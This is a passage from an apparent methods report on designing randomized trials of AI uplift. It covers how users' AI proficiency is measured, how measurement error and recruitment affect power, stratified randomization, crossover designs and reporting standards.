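In a work sample, participants complete a short task with a fixed model and researchers score the result. Jin and colleagues' chart exercise would qualify, although they used it to check their test rather than to measure proficiency. With a chatbot's help, participants wrote 100 words about how two nurses had managed their patients. They also answered six questions, such as which activity had taken up most of the nurses' time.

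A work sample shows what people do, so it can reveal that someone never checks answers or always leaves out information the model needs. There is still little evidence that work samples predict success on a new task. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a study by Bogart and colleagues in a US Navy robotics training programme, where a job simulation was more informative about applied AI skill than generic tests. Riedl and Weidmann found that working alone and working with AI are distinct abilities, which also suggests that scores on AI-assisted tasks can capture something an ordinary test would miss. But none of these studies compared reported use, self-ratings, a knowledge test and a work sample in the same people, so it is not known how much better the work sample would do.

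Luck has a large influence on any single task, because the model may happen to give one person a better answer. Researchers can reduce that influence by averaging over several tasks. If one task has reliability r, then k similar tasks have reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, four tasks give a reliability of 0.5 and 16 tasks give 0.8. At ten minutes each, 16 tasks would take two hours and 40 minutes, which is reasonable before an eight-week laboratory trial but not before a one-hour experiment. By the same formula, cutting the GLAT from 20 questions to five of similar quality would reduce its reliability from 0.8 to 0.5.

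### How measurement error hides differences in uplift

A score that contains a lot of chance makes skilled and unskilled users look more alike than they are. Psychologists treat an observed score as a true score plus random error, and define reliability as

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Suppose uplift rises by 1 percentage point for each point of true proficiency, and a test measures proficiency with a reliability of 0.5. Half the variance in test scores is then measurement error, so people who score 1 point above average are, on average, only half a point above average in true proficiency. Uplift therefore rises by only 0.5 percentage points for each point on the test.

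Part of that drop occurs because observed scores are more spread out. One standard deviation on the test is 14.1 points, which corresponds to 7.1 percentage points of uplift, compared with 10 for a perfect test. The sample needed to detect the pattern is inversely proportional to the square of this uplift figure, so the trial needs about twice as many people ((10 / 7.1)² ≈ 2).

In general, the estimated slope per point is the true slope multiplied by the measure's reliability, and the estimated slope per standard deviation is the true slope multiplied by the square root of reliability. The required sample is the number needed with perfect measurement divided by reliability. The last column below shows the required sample for a trial like Active Site's, which would need about 960 participants to detect a 1.5-fold change in the odds ratio for AI access per standard deviation of a perfectly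 measured trait.

| Reliability | Slope per point | Slope per observed standard deviation | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 960 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 89% | 1,200 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 1,370 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 1,920 |

The same thing happens when researchers sort people into groups. In the script trial, uplift is 5 points for people like Ruth and 40 for people like Tom. If a questionnaire puts 15 per cent of each kind in the wrong group, the group labelled practised will show an uplift of about 35 points and the other group about 10. The gap between the groups shrinks from 35 points to 24.5, and researchers again need about twice as many people to detect it.

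These calculations assume that the errors are random and equally large in both arms. Such errors bias the comparison between users but not the trial's average uplift. If a team knows the reliability, it can estimate the true slope by dividing the measured slope per point by the reliability. This correction widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so the pattern is no easier to detect.

A test's published reliability may also be too high for a particular trial if the participants differ less in skill than the people originally tested. For example, a test would have a reliability of 0.8 in a mixed population where true scores have a variance of 4 and errors a variance of 1. If a trial recruited only students, and the standard deviation of their true scores was half as large, the variance of their true scores would be 1. With the same error variance, the reliability would fall to 0.5.

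A reliable test may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a questionnaire gives very consistent scores that correlate only 0.3 with the proficiency that affects uplift. The slope per standard deviation would then be 30 per cent of its true size, and the trial would need about 11 times as many people to detect it with the same power. With a correlation of 0.1, it would need 100 times as many. Self-ratings may be easy to add to a trial, but finding no relationship between them and uplift would be very weak evidence that proficiency has no effect.

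### What usage records show about practice

Developers' usage records cover far more people than any trial and avoid the problems of self-report. Anthropic's Economic Index found that longer-standing Claude users had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. This gap may arise because people learn, because unsuccessful users leave, or because experienced users attempt different tasks.

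Departures alone could explain all 5 points. Suppose half of 100 new users succeed in 60 per cent of their conversations and half in 40 per cent, for an average of 50 per cent. Over six months nobody improves, but five of the more successful users and 35 of the less successful ones leave. The remaining 60 succeed 55 per cent of the time on average. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude.

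Experienced users also give Claude different tasks. The newest users devoted 44 per cent of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38 per cent for people who had signed up a year earlier, whose prompts also took nearly a year more schooling to understand. Even within a narrow kind of task, one person's financial model may be much harder to build than another's. Claude also judges the success of a conversation from what is in it, and might well have counted Ruth's as a success because the script ran.

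Following the same people over time deals with departures more directly. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. Task completion rose by only 0 to 2 per cent. The difference between frequent and occasional users was about ten times as large and was present from the start. Completion also rose among users as a whole, but mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from those who joined earlier.

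This is evidence against a large effect of practice, though the measure of completion was poor. A language model labelled each conversation, and when two people labelled a sample by hand, they agreed only 62 per cent of the time. In many "incomplete" conversations, the user had no definite task and had typed something like "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete the task was. People may also have attempted harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some learning. The data are from 2024 and from a chatbot that people used mostly to look up information, so they may not describe people who now use AI agents for work.

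OpenAI has published comparable data on use, but not on success. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at first, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks is cumulative, so it can't fall even if somebody settles into a narrow routine. Bing Copilot users did narrow their use, with the number of different purposes and subjects in each quarter of their history falling by about 10 to 30 per cent.

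*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that people whose early requests were more varied went on using a chatbot for longer. Long-standing users may therefore have been more exploratory than new users from the start, which makes comparisons between the two groups even harder to interpret.

Time since signing up is therefore a poor measure of proficiency. The Copilot results suggest that how often people use AI, and what for, would be more informative. A developer could isolate learning by inviting a random group of new users to do the same kinds of task when they join and again six months later, even if they have stopped using the product by then.

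Records can also show how people use a model. In its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or questioning the model's reasoning. Users refined their requests in 85.7 per cent of conversations, and those conversations contained an average of 2.67 other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Some of that difference could arise because longer conversations give people more chances to show each behaviour. The framework behind the index has 13 more behaviours that can't be observed in chat records, and Anthropic did not measure whether the conversations succeeded. The list may be useful for scoring a work sample, but researchers would first need to find out which behaviours lead to better results.

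### Measuring persistence before the trial

Persistence is harder to measure than knowledge, and there doesn't seem to be a validated test of persistence with AI. The closest evidence comes from *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which analysed undergraduates' conversations. One student worked through 141 turns of ChatGPT errors by methodically trying variations in a line of code. Students whose conversations contained unintended or inconsistent answers had a hazard ratio of 0.01 for stopping their use of ChatGPT, which would mean they were about a hundredth as likely to stop at any given time. An effect that large is hard to believe, and it may partly arise because people who use ChatGPT for longer have more time to run into errors.

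Staying with a product for months is also different from persisting with a problem for an hour. Researchers running an uplift trial could measure this persistence directly by giving participants a few short tasks in which a scripted chatbot's first answer always contains a mistake. They would record whether each participant notices the mistake, what they try next, and whether they stop once the answer is right. Everyone would face the same mistakes, and testing participants before assigning them to groups would avoid the problem of post-treatment variables.

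Message counts alone would not measure skill, because a participant can send 20 messages by repeating the same request, and one who pastes in the error message and solves the problem in two turns may look as if they gave up early. Including a similar puzzle without AI would also help distinguish skill from determination. Someone who keeps trying at both puzzles is probably just determined, and would be as determined in the control arm. Someone who gives up only when the chatbot fails may not know that a second attempt often works.

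### Separating proficiency from knowledge and reasoning

In Jin and colleagues' study, the ability to read charts predicted performance with the chatbot better than the GLAT did. As a measure of AI proficiency, the chart task would have given high scores to people who were good with charts. A work sample for a biology trial should therefore come from a different field, such as household accounts, and include all the facts participants need, so that knowing biology gives nobody an advantage.

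Reasoning ability is harder to exclude, because it helps with almost any task and any multiple-choice test. AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on another test of AI knowledge, but at only 0.04 with self-ratings. The two tests probably correlate partly because both measure knowledge of AI, and partly because people who reason and read well do better on both. Researchers can estimate how much of the pattern reasoning ability explains by giving participants a separate reasoning test, as Active Site did.

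Another option is to have each person do one task alone and a similar one with a model, then subtract. This removes much of the effect of reasoning, but it also removes real differences and leaves the errors from both scores. If each score has a reliability of 0.8 and the two have a correlation of 0.6, the reliability of the difference is

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

The trial would then need twice as many participants as with a perfect measure, even though each score was fairly reliable. People who do well alone also have less room to improve, so a small difference between their two scores may not mean they use AI badly. It is usually better to keep the scores separate and test whether uplift varies with the AI-assisted score among people who do equally well alone.

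### Why the tests go out of date

Some GLAT questions already look dated. One is scored on the assumption that a language model is unlikely to summarize the latest financial trends accurately in real time, because its knowledge stops at a cutoff date. Many chatbots can now search the web, so an experienced user might reasonably choose an answer that is scored as wrong. In another, which asks what generative AI does accurately, diagnosing rare diseases is scored as a wrong answer. If questions like these start to penalize the people who know current models best, the test becomes less reliable and may rank some users in the wrong order. Jin and colleagues say the GLAT will need regular updates.

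Skilled behaviour also looks different depending on the interface. In the AI Fluency Index, refining a request over several turns was associated with every other sign of fluency. But in its June report, Anthropic found that people writing a blog post or article in its chat and Cowork products typically went back and forth 13 times, while a typical Claude Code session for the same purpose had one human prompt. A test that gave points for follow-up messages would underrate somebody who wrote one thorough instruction and let an agent do the rest.

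Working with agents also requires skills that people rarely need in a chat window. Users have to decide which files an agent may change, notice when its plan no longer fits the facts, and check that it ran the tests it reported running. *Beyond AI Literacy* found no validated test for individuals that covers all of these skills.

Work samples are easier to update, because researchers can replace the model and keep the task. Scores from different years are then hard to compare unless researchers also give the older model to a random part of the later group, which is possible only while the developer keeps that model available.

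## Recruiting, randomizing and analysing with skill in mind

A team that wants to learn how AI skill affects uplift makes its most important decisions before the trial begins. If no skilled users take part, the team cannot estimate their uplift from the data. A sample of 150 participants may be large enough to estimate average uplift but far too small to compare different kinds of users.

### Whose uplift the trial should estimate

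The team should first write down its target population, including how well those people use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to define the population by both domain expertise and AI literacy, and to compare the people they recruited with that population, overall and in each arm. "Adults with no biology training" is too loose, since it covers both Ruth and Tom. "Adults with no biology training who use a chatbot every week" is better, because a reader can check whether the participants fit it.

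Substitute participants can differ from the target population in both subject knowledge and skill with language models. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recruited law students for a study of AI in legal work because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Students know less law than lawyers and may be more used to chatbots. If both differences raise uplift, the trial could considerably overstate the benefit to lawyers.

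Nobody can survey the target population of a misuse trial, so researchers can only guess how skilled attackers are at using AI. They should therefore estimate uplift at several levels of skill instead of assuming a single mix. Readers can then use the estimate that matches how skilled they expect attackers to be.

### Measuring before assignment

The guidelines recommend measuring AI literacy and domain expertise before randomization and recording when each was measured. They describe these two traits as the strongest expected moderators of AI's effects.

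The Active Site trial measured some traits much later, with surveys at the fifth session and a test of nonverbal reasoning at the end of the eight weeks. Only 127 of the 153 participants took the test. If access to the models had affected who stayed, people with the same reasoning score could have differed between the arms in other ways. Any such bias was probably small, because nearly equal numbers left early or missed too many sessions (12 in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm).

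### Screening, sampling across the range, and oversampling

A team can screen applicants with a proficiency test and admit only those who score well. Screening suits a safety team that wants to know what a model could do for practised users, and it can also make a trial much smaller. In the script example, practised users gain 40 percentage points and unpractised users gain 5. With an ordinary significance test, a trial of about 50 practised users would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting their uplift. If only a fifth of participants were practised, the average uplift would be 12 points and the trial would need about 550 people for the same chance of detecting it.

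If a team admits only practised users and a fifth of applicants are practised, it has to test 750 people to find 150, and it learns nothing about uplift among the other 600. An imperfect test also lets in some unpractised users. If it misclassifies 15 per cent of each group, 17 practised and 12 unpractised users pass out of every 100 applicants. Only 59 per cent of those admitted are then practised, and the average uplift among everyone admitted is about 26 points instead of 40. A higher pass mark would help, but the team would have to test more people. Screening for unskilled users has a further problem, because anyone who wants the payment can do badly on purpose.

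The team could instead admit people in the same proportions as the target population. The plain average then describes that population, but there may be too few skilled users to say much about them. The team could also oversample, which means recruiting so that a rare group makes up a larger share of the trial than of the population. The table compares these choices for a trial of 150 people, with half in each arm, when a fifth of the population is practised. It assumes a pass-or-fail outcome with a standard deviation of 0.5.

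| Recruitment | Practised users | Standard error of their uplift | Standard error of the population's average uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised users only | 150 | 8.2 points | No estimate |
| In proportion to the population | 30 | 18.3 points | 8.2 points |
| Half practised, half not | 75 | 11.5 points | 9.5 points |

Oversampling makes the estimate for practised users much more precise. But to estimate the average, the team then has to weight its results back to the population's proportions, which makes that estimate as imprecise as if the trial had lost about 40 of its 150 participants. Oversampling is therefore a good choice if the main question is about skill, but not if the team only needs the average.

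A team can go further and recruit only from the top and bottom thirds of test scores. If scores follow a bell curve and uplift rises steadily with skill, the difference in uplift between these two groups is 37 per cent larger than between the upper and lower halves, so the trial needs only a little over half as many people to detect it. But because nobody in the middle takes part, the team can't check whether uplift does rise steadily.

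These methods don't work if skilled users refuse to join, as METR found when programmers would not risk having to work without AI. Studies should report how many people declined, along with the test scores of any who took the test first.

### Stratified randomization with 150 people

Suppose 150 people have taken the test, and the team sorts them into low, middle and high groups of 50 using cut-offs it fixed in advance. It puts the 50 names in the low group in random order, then assigns the first 25 to the AI arm and the other 25 to the control arm. It does the same with the middle and high groups. Each arm ends up with 75 people, 25 from each skill level.

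If the team had drawn 75 of the 150 names without sorting them first, the high group would probably have split unevenly. A split of 30 to 20 or worse would happen about 12 per cent of the time.

When people enrol over several weeks, the team can't shuffle a whole skill group at once, but it can randomize in blocks, so that of every four people who join a group, two go to each arm in random order. The guidelines recommend blocks within groups for any trial with fewer than 500 participants. Sorting people by skill doesn't make the arms more balanced unless the team also uses blocks or a fixed split. If it tosses a separate coin for each person, the chance of imbalance is the same as without sorting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* calls its procedure "stratified simple randomization", which usually means separate tosses. A report that mentions stratification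 should therefore explain how the team assigned people to arms within each group.

Staff who know the next assignment could steer a promising participant into a particular arm, and the last assignment in a block of four is easy to predict. Active Site guarded against this by randomizing all 153 people in one batch. An independent statistician ran the randomization program using public random numbers from a time registered in advance, and staff could not see the resulting list.

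Stratification balances the arms but doesn't change the mix of participants. With the earlier uplifts of 2, 10 and 25 points for low, middle and high skill, a trial with 50 people at each skill level will tend to find an average uplift of 12.3 points, however well its arms match. The population with many practised users would gain 14.4 points on average.

Stratification also does not show why skilled users gain more. Those with high skill scores may also be younger, better at reasoning or more patient with software. Only a trial that randomizes training could show whether raising someone's score would raise their uplift.

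The gain in precision is also modest. With uplifts of 2, 10 and 25 points, stratifying a trial of 150 people shrinks the standard error of the average by at most about 1 per cent. With people like Ruth and Tom, it shrinks by at most 3 per cent. Stratification is still worth doing because it takes almost no extra work once people have taken the test, prevents the occasional draw that leaves the arms unbalanced in skill, and guarantees enough people in each arm to compare skill groups.

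Stratifying into too many groups reduces the benefit. Three levels of AI skill, three of biology knowledge, two session times and two sites make 36 combinations, with about four people in each. If the team randomizes in blocks of four, many blocks will never fill, and the number of highly skilled users will typically differ between the arms by about three. The difference would be about one if the team stratified by AI skill alone, and seven if it assigned people by coin toss. Some combinations will contain only one person, who can't be compared with anyone in the same group. The guidelines' recommendation sets no limit on the number of groups. A trial of this size should probably stratify by one or two traits and account for the rest in the analysis.

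### Adjusting for skill in the analysis

Covariate adjustment uses a statistical model to account for traits that the team measured beforehand. Let A be 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for the others, and let S be a person's score on the proficiency test. A common model is

outcome = b₀ + b₁A + b₂S + b₃(A × S) + error

The uplift for somebody with score S is b₁ + b₃S, so b₃, the interaction coefficient, is how much uplift changes with each point on the test. An analyst who leaves out the interaction term adjusts for skill but assumes that everyone gains the same amount.

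The coefficient b₁ is the uplift for someone who scored zero, but it can be mistaken for the average uplift. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, the average score is 5, and uplift is 2 + 3S percentage points. The software will report b₁ as 2, although the average uplift is 17 points. Subtracting 5 from every score before fitting the model would make b₁ equal 17.

Adjustment can use the full skill score, unlike stratification, which sorts participants into two or three groups. Splitting people at the median treats someone just above it like the best user in the trial. If scores follow a bell curve and uplift rises steadily with skill, a team that compares only the two halves needs about 57 per cent more participants to detect that rise than one that uses the full score. A team can still randomize within groups and then use the full score in the analysis.

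Adjustment can also make the estimate of average uplift more precise, but AI proficiency is a poor choice for this because it helps people mainly in the AI arm and so predicts little of the variation across the whole trial. A trait that predicts success in both arms works much better. If scores on a short unaided version of the task have a correlation of 0.6 with the final result, adjusting for them removes 36 per cent of the variance, and 150 people give about as much precision as 234 would without adjustment. The guidelines recommend collecting such a measure. Reasoning scores could have served this purpose in the Active Site trial if everyone had taken the test at the start.

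Researchers should register a plan that specifies the covariates before anyone sees the results, since an analyst who tries ten sets can report the most flattering one. The plan should include the groups used for stratification. McCaslin and colleagues mention covariate adjustment as one reason to collect data on AI experience, education and cognitive traits.

### How many people an interaction needs

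Suppose a trial has 150 people, half of them practised users, and half of each kind in each arm. A pass-or-fail outcome has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, which comes to 0.5 when half of the participants succeed. The standard error of the average uplift is then

0.5 × √(1/75 + 1/75) = 0.082

To have an 80 per cent chance of being detected, an effect must again be about 2.8 standard errors, which in this trial is an average uplift of about 23 percentage points.

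To test whether practised users gain more, the team estimates uplift separately in each half and subtracts. Each half has 75 people, or 37.5 per arm on average, so each uplift has a standard error of 0.115. Subtracting one noisy estimate from another combines their errors:

√(0.115² + 0.115²) = 0.163

This is twice the standard error of the average, so the trial can detect a difference between the groups only if it is at least about 46 points. With 30 practised users and 120 others, the smallest detectable difference would be 57 points.

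The difference in uplift between two equal skill groups has twice the standard error of the average uplift, so detecting a difference as large as the average takes four times as many participants. Active Site chose its sample of about 150 to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 21.6-point difference between its arms with a one-sided test. By the same calculation, it would have needed about 600 participants to detect a 21.6-point difference in uplift between two equal skill groups.

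The guidelines' figure of about four times the sample for an interaction as for a main effect is right only when the two are equally large. Interactions are often smaller. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a statistics blog post, assumes that they are half as large as main effects. Halving an effect quadruples the required sample, which raises the multiple from four to 16. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern, with required samples of 664, 2,656 and 10,624 as the interaction halves each time.

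*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the shape of the interaction matters as much as these rules. An interaction is much easier to detect when skill determines whether AI helps at all than when skill makes a useful tool somewhat more useful. The table shows how many people are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting each effect, with two equal groups.

| Uplift, practised users | Uplift, other users | Average | Difference | People needed to detect the average | People needed to detect the difference |
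|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | −20 points | 0 | 40 points | None would suffice | 196 |
| 40 points | 0 | 20 points | 40 points | 196 | 196 |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points | 196 | 785 |
| 25 points | 15 points | 20 points | 10 points | 196 | 3,140 |

A team that ignores these numbers will usually find no significant interaction, and any it does find will be misleading. According to the 2018 post, if 1,000 studies each had 80 per cent power for the main effect and the interaction were half as large, about 110 would report a significant interaction. In the trial of 150, an interaction half as large as the detectable average would be about 11 points, but an estimate has to reach 32 points to be significant. Any significant estimate would therefore exaggerate the interaction by a factor of about three or more.

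Comparing significance levels is a common mistake. Imagine that the trial with three equal skill groups produced these results.

| AI proficiency | Success with AI | Success without AI | Uplift (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 4 points (−23 to 31) |
| Middle | 13 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 12 points (−15 to 39) |
| High | 17 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 28 points (1 to 55) |

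The difference in uplift between the high and low groups is 24 points, with a confidence interval from −14 to 62. These results therefore don't establish that AI helps only skilled users, even though the uplift is statistically significant in the high group and not in the low group. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists inferring a difference from such a pattern among the likely reasons why so many small studies seem to find interactions. It also calculates that if a first study needed 100 people to find an effect in one group, showing that the effect is 70 per cent smaller in another group takes 800 people.

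Under the guidelines, new causal claims should meet a stricter significance threshold of 0.005. With 150 people, this raises the smallest detectable average effect from 23 to 30 points and the smallest detectable difference between groups from 46 to 60. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but few misuse trials could then detect an effect of skill. For this question, reporting the estimate and its interval, which the guidelines also require, seems more useful than reporting whether the result is significant.

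A better outcome measure can recover some statistical power. Active Site's researchers calculated that, at the success rate they observed in the control arm, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, because so few people finished. They also recorded how far each person got through the steps of each task. Testing whether AI experience changed that progress might have been more informative than their comparison of success at cell culture, because everyone who started a task would have contributed information.

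Teams can also pool their data. Sixteen trials of 150 people each could together detect an interaction half the size of the average effect that one trial could detect alone. The teams would have to give participants the same proficiency test and share individual results. The guidelines already recommend sharing participant-level data, but teams that now work separately would have to agree on a common test.

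### Giving each person both conditions

After the Active Site trial, a critic proposed a crossover design for testing experts. Each person would do one task with only the internet and a similar task with a language model, and half would start with the model. This compares each person with themselves, which is useful because experts vary so much that two small groups may not be comparable.

A crossover trial, in which each participant does one task with the model and one without, removes any stable difference between participants that affects both tasks equally, such as reasoning ability or years in a laboratory. If the correlation between a person's two results is ρ, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many participants as a two-arm trial to reach the same precision, or a quarter as many when ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, a crossover with 150 people could detect an average uplift of about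 11 points. It could also detect a 23-point difference in uplift between two equally sized skill groups, whereas a two-arm trial of the same size could detect only a difference of 46 points or more.

In a crossover, AI skill affects only the task done with the model, so it doesn't cancel out of the difference between a person's two results. This is useful because that difference is a noisy estimate of the person's uplift, which the team can compare with their score on the proficiency test. But neither a crossover nor stratification can correct for recruiting the wrong people.

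The main problem is that people learn. Suppose 40 per cent succeed without AI, the true uplift is 20 points, and practice raises everyone's success by 10 points on the second task. People who start without AI go from 40 to 70 per cent, an apparent uplift of 30 points. People who start with AI go from 60 to 50 per cent, an apparent uplift of 10 points. The average is 20 points, so reversing the order for half the group cancels out the effect of ordinary practice.

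Now suppose that people who start with the model also learn enough from it to add 12 points to their unaided success on the second task. With this carryover effect, they succeed 60 per cent of the time with the model and 62 per cent without it, so their apparent uplift is −2 points and the trial's estimate falls to 14. If only unpractised users learn this much from the model, the estimate is 6 points too low for them and correct for practised users, so the trial overestimates the difference that skill makes.

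Carryover from AI is a realistic worry. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, support agents kept some of their extra speed when their AI assistant was offline. Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first one wears off, but a person who has learned how to keep cells alive won't forget it in two weeks. The team could avoid carryover by analysing only the first task, but it would then have an ordinary two-arm trial and need as many participants as one.

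The two tasks also have to be equally hard, or the team has to randomize which one people do with the model. A crossover suits short, separate problems, such as diagnosing different patients or fixing unrelated scripts. It is a poor fit for a trial like Active Site's, because learning the techniques was the whole task. Under the guidelines, researchers should check how sensitive their results are to learning and task order. In a crossover, those checks should be part of the main analysis.

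### What to report

Two documents offer detailed advice on reporting. McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard for benchmarks and include an appendix of preliminary advice on uplift studies in chemistry and biology, based on interviews with people who have run such studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials in any field, though nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

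| Question | McCaslin and colleagues' appendix | *Principles and Guidelines* |
|---|---|---|
| What should researchers report about participants' AI skill? | Their existing AI experience | Their AI literacy, compared with the target population and between arms |
| When should they measure it? | No advice | Before randomization |
| Should they stratify by it? | No advice | Yes |
| How should they handle AI training? | Disclose it, and consider giving it to both arms | Avoid combining AI access with extra training |
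| Should they report uplift by skill? | No advice | Yes, with planned interaction tests |
| What should they say about sample size? | What the study has the power to show | The power calculation, and any lack of power for subgroups |

The guidelines mostly complement McCaslin and colleagues' advice, and on training both lead to the same design, in which everyone takes the same course before randomization. McCaslin and colleagues worry that a course given only to the AI arm could teach its members some biology, while the guidelines recommend that the arms differ only in AI access. A shared course also narrows the range of skill, so a team that mainly wants to compare skilled and unskilled users may prefer to give no course.

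Even careful papers can be unclear about who received training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* states several times that everyone took the four-hour course, but its description of the arms lists "LLM training" only for the AI arm. If the AI arm alone had taken the course, the result would combine the effects of access and training.

A study should include a table showing how many participants in each arm had each level of skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports only that "some participants" had relevant experience with AI, so readers can't tell how many did or whether they were all in one arm. If the researchers measured skill with a published test, readers could also compare the study's participants with other groups.

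Results for each skill group should include the success rate in each arm and the uplift. Each uplift needs a confidence interval, and so does the difference in uplift between groups. The team should say whether it planned this comparison before seeing the data. If the trial was too small to detect a plausible difference, the team should report the smallest difference the trial could have detected, because readers may otherwise take "no significant interaction" as evidence that skill doesn't affect uplift.

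Researchers should specify in the main claim which users it applies to. For the imaginary trial with three skill groups, it could read: "Among 150 adults who had never programmed, a third at each level of AI proficiency, access to the chatbot raised the share who fixed a script within an hour by 15 percentage points compared with web search alone (95 per cent confidence interval −1 to 30)." Researchers could add in a second sentence that the participants had no AI training, that the trial could not reliably detect differences between skill groups, and that the result may not hold for a population with a different mix of skill.
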